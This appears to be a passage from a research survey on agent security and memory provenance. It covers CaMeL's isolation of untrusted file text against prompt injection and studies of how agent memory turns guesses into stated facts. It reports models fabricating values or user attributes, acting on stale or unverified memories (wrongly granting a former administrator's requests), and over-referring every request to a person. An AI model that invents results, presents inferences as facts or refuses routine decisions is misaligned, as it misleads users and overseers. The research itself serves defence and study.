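Text in the file can't add steps to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The design also prevents the earlier error with the invented result, because the planning model finishes the program before there is a count, and the comparison uses the value the interpreter stored. But the extracting model could still make up a number. The interpreter would store it as a value from the file, so the tag would identify the correct document but wouldn't show whether the model had read it correctly.

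*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with comparable performance on the tasks. These protections don't depend on the model following a tag, since the interpreter can refuse to run a tool call. But they make the agent less flexible. Tasks such as "do whatever the email asks" are hard to plan in advance, because the agent has to read the email before it can choose the steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to groups of agents, predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

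*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. Rules in this language can forbid an event or require that it eventually happen. In principle, a rule could reject a plan that ends by announcing that summary.md is saved but has no step to save it.

Checking the announcement itself is harder. The interpreter can trace a variable to the tool that produced it, but a sentence such as "I saved the summary" has no source record unless the developer has the program build it from a stored confirmation. If the model writes the sentence itself, someone still has to compare it with the log.

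## How can an agent's long-term memory record where each item came from?

Role markers and CaMeL's record of each value cover a single session. Many agents also keep memories for weeks or months. They usually store a rewritten version of what happened instead of the original conversation, and each rewrite can omit where the information came from.

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Mem0, a memory product for agents, calls a language model twice to store a fact. In the first call, the model extracts facts from each pair of messages. In the second, it compares each new fact with similar stored ones and decides whether to add it, update an old fact or delete one. Some systems also condense old memories into summaries. When stored memories might be useful, the program searches them by meaning or keyword and puts the best matches in the model's context.

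The stored facts can be very short. *NeuSymMS* (2026) describes a small model that turns conversation into records with a subject, a relation, a value, a confidence score and a scope, such as "user, lives_in, Toronto, 0.95, user". None of these fields shows who stated the fact.

Some stored items are conclusions that nobody stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memory, which is extracting a fact from what the user said, from inference, which is deriving something new from that fact. If a user mentions a child's dentist appointment, the appointment is a memory and "the user is a parent" is an inference, but the two look alike once they are stored in the same list.

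In this invented example, a guess becomes a fact in two rewrites:

1. The user asks for train times to Lyon and, a month later, to Milan.
2. The agent writes a note: "The user may prefer trains (my guess, from two searches)."
3. In the first rewrite, a summary shortens the note to "The user may prefer trains". **This step loses the source.**
4. In the second rewrite, the system merges the line into a profile made up of plain facts: "The user prefers trains".
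5. The user asks for a trip to Berlin, and the agent books a nine-hour train journey without looking at flights.

After step 3, the line no longer shows whether it was the agent's guess or something the user said. After step 4, it no longer shows any doubt. The guess could be wrong if, for example, the airlines were on strike both times and the user dislikes trains. If the system then stores "the user took the train to Berlin", the agent's own choice becomes further evidence for its guess, as in the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues describe.

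Real products make similar rewrites. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave Mem0 and another product, LangMem, four conversations that mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. Alice later lost that access in a session the products did not receive. Both stored the promotion as a plain fact every time, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent that relied on these memories wrongly granted 69 per cent of Alice's requests with Mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the memory and the agent wrongly granted none of her requests.

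In a related test, both products turned every second-hand remark about Alice's promotion into a confident statement, while a store that saved each message word for word never did.

### How guesses about users get into memory

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models go beyond what they know about a user. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims in the replies into restatements, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. The last two count as over-inference. A human annotator checked a sample of 400 claims and agreed with Claude about which were over-inference 95 per cent of the time.

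Over-inference made up 35 per cent of the claims for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 49 per cent for the worst, Qwen3-8B. It was more common in descriptions of homes (58 per cent) than in gift suggestions (27 per cent). Describing a stranger's home from three facts requires making things up, so the rates partly reflect the tasks. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and give the evidence for each item, the judge rejected less than 5 per cent of the items. The models could mostly keep to the evidence when a task required it, but didn't in ordinary replies.

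The models also classified their own claims, and those that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it. Qwen3-8B put its rate at 13 per cent and the judge put it at 49, while Kimi K2.5 put its own at 58 per cent and the judge put it at 43. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, but the confidence interval ran from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Either way, a low self-reported rate is no reason to trust one model over another. Self-assessment was more useful within a single model, where it helped identify which replies contained more over-inference, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.83.

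These claims appeared in replies, not in a memory store, but some extractors, including the one in *NeuSymMS*, can read the agent's replies as well as the user's messages. If an agent writes that the user's flat is "probably modern and minimalist", the extractor may record this as a fact about the user.

In a small pilot, the researchers had the models maintain profiles of two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, partly because the researchers told the models to keep earlier attributes. But GPT-5.5 still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the person had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling every stored item as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence, or generated without evidence.

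### Four ways to store the source

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) presents a memory system that stores what people said separately from what the system concluded from it. The system saves each message as a permanent evidence record, with its speaker, time and session. A language model then proposes facts, which Joshi calls beliefs. Before a belief is stored, a program checks that its wording overlaps with the evidence, its subject appears there, its dates and amounts match, and it keeps any negation or uncertainty. Each accepted belief links to its evidence. In one audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed beliefs.

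In the train example, the checks should reject "the user prefers trains", because the user only asked for train times. But word overlap is a rough test of support, and the belief might pass because both it and the evidence mention trains.

Agent Zero Memory has three stores: a timeline of events, a graph that connects people and projects to those events, and a set of curated notes. Every item records when the system created it, where the original material is, and one of five origins, such as dialogue, document or inference. The system could therefore mark the preference for trains as its own inference. Its "citation lock" lets the model cite only items it has opened, and requires it to decline to answer if those items don't support what it would say.

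Zhu and Wu argue that the lock rules out fabrication. The software can ensure that a model has opened the items it cites, but deciding whether an item supports a claim takes judgement. A model could still open the record of the Lyon search and cite it as proof that the user prefers trains.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, draw directly on the 1993 source-monitoring account by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay. "Provenance-role collapse" is their term for what happens when quotations, search cues and conclusions all become the same kind of text. Their system, MEMIR, gives each a separate type. Only a "claim" can count as a fact, and every claim x must satisfy

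∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of word-for-word passages from the conversation and sup(x) contains the passages that support x. In words, every claim needs at least one supporting quotation. If a search finds a name or a passage, the system passes it on only as part of a claim it belongs to. The rule doesn't restrict who said the quoted words, so a claim could rest on one of the agent's own replies.

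Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, focus on whether a stored value is still current. Their system stores memory as a graph that links each value to the observation it came from and to the value it replaced. Each value has a status, such as active, contested or superseded. Suppose an agent records a client's budget as $30,000, then reads that it rose to $50,000, and later learns that the $50,000 was a mistake. The system follows the link back and restores the $30,000. If two messages give different rooms for a meeting, it keeps both until a later message shows which is right. The status serves a similar purpose to Schnider's proposed reality filter, which marks thoughts that no longer apply to the present.

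The researchers tested these designs mainly on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which ask questions about conversations spread over many sessions, and on BEAM-100K, which uses conversations of about 100,000 tokens:

| Design | When a fact changes | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Eywa | Marks the old belief as superseded and leaves the evidence alone | LoCoMo: 90.2% correct; LongMemEval: 88.2% |
| Agent Zero Memory | Adds a new dated event and keeps the old one | LongMemEval: 95.6%; LoCoMo: 93.6% |
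| MEMIR | Keeps both claims, and a model picks the current one when answering | BEAM-100K: score of 48.3, against 40.7 for the next best system |
| Memory of Memory | Makes the new value current and keeps the old one behind it | LongMemEval: 52.6%, against 50.8% for the next best system |

The rows aren't comparable. On LongMemEval, for instance, Zhu and Wu got their best result with GPT-5.5, while Qin and Lu used a model with 4 billion parameters.

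The small gain for Memory of Memory is within the margin of error. Its main advantage is that it gives fewer out-of-date answers. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, it gave the old value 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 19.4 per cent for MemoryOS, another memory system, because it dropped retrieved messages that later ones had superseded. But it also dropped some messages that were still needed, which lowered its accuracy on these questions from 69.2 to 65.4 per cent.

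In a separate test with 140 simulated household scenes, the system restored the correct value after every mistaken update, but never when the old values had been deleted. The updates in that test were explicit, however. When the system had to answer ordinary questions from its graph alone, it gave out-of-date answers 33.3 per cent of the time, partly because its small model missed changes that users mentioned only in passing.

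### Correct answers and correct sources

The main benchmarks score whether an agent's answers are correct, but not whether it recorded their sources correctly. If the user in the train example does prefer trains, an agent that guessed this and recorded it as the user's own statement would get full marks. A test of source accuracy would also have to check whether the user ever said so. The test of out-of-date answers checks whether a value is current, but not who supplied it.

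All four papers evaluate their authors' own systems, and Zhu and Wu work for Zero Labs, the company behind Agent Zero Memory. They didn't test the system without its citation lock or without any of its three stores, so it's unclear how much these features contribute. Jin and colleagues removed parts of MEMIR one at a time and report that the separate types helped, but this may simply be because well-organised records make answers easier to find.

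With GPT-4o, Eywa correctly answered all 70 LongMemEval questions about something a user had said in a single session, but only 73.2 per cent of the 56 about something the assistant had said. The links to evidence also make failures easier to diagnose. Of the 59 remaining errors in that run, Joshi traced 12 to facts the system had never extracted and 27 to facts it had failed to retrieve.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do and why, found the same gap more widely. Neither of the two memory benchmarks it catalogues tests whether a stored item can be traced to its source. All seven memory systems it compares at least partially support recording what they write and retrieve, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or fully checks memories against evidence. The only systems that fully do either are security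 tools that monitor the memory from outside, and their findings don't last beyond the session. The comparison doesn't include the four designs above, and the survey team rated the systems without an independent second coder.

Source accuracy is also hard to measure. If an agent reads a web page and a user's message that agree, then stores one fact, annotators may disagree about whether the fact came from the page, the message or both. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring each link separately and giving less weight to those that annotators dispute. They also suggest reporting two groups of links separately, those that software recorded and those that a model inferred, because only the recorded links can be checked against a log.

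The survey also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A complete trace would connect the line about trains to the Berlin booking it caused, but the line was only a guess, so it doesn't support the booking.

### When labels are wrong, lost or ignored

People infer a memory's source from details that a stored line such as "the user prefers trains" lacks. Without a label, an agent has little except the wording to show where the line came from. A stored label avoids this problem, though labels can fail in other ways. A link to the original message also lets the agent check what someone actually wrote, which people usually can't do with their memories.

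A label can be wrong from the start, for instance if it names a tool as the source of a result that a helper agent made up. Judging by its self-assessment, Qwen3-8B would probably label many of its own guesses as reasonable inferences. A false statement can also have a correct label. Joshi points out that a link to the evidence shows that someone said something, but not whether it was true or sarcastic.

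Summaries can drop labels for source and certainty. In earlier work, Kwon found that 55 per cent of memories based on hearsay in conversations no longer showed how reliable the claim was, compared with 7 per cent of those based on business email. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon then tested whether the label's form matters. Each of 60 claims came with its source and certainty, either in labelled fields or in brackets after the sentence. A model had to compress each claim and seven other notes into 25 words or fewer.

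Claude Haiku 4.5 kept some sign of the source or uncertainty for 30.3 per cent of the claims with labelled fields and 14.4 per cent of those with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 56.1 and 40.8 per cent. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. The test was harsh, and the models lost much less when they had more room. Kwon compares the labelled fields to languages whose grammar requires speakers to show whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English doesn't require this, so a model summarising English can leave it out.

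An agent can also ignore a source label when it reads the memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave five models the false memory that Alice was an administrator, worded in different ways. When the memory stated this as a fact, all five wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference to four models, and lowered the rate to 47 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the memory said Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none of the requests and the other three granted 24 to 40 per cent. The models responded much more to how confident the memory sounded than to its stated source.

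In another version of the test, an explicit warning that nobody had verified the memory reduced wrong decisions from 77 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. An instruction not to trust the memory prevented wrong decisions in all five models, but only because they referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

The three models that Kwon tested with an up-to-date staff directory made the right decision every time, because they could check the memory against it. The directory was always accurate, but real records may not be. Rereading the original conversation wouldn't have helped with Alice's access, because that conversation was correct at the time and the change happened elsewhere.
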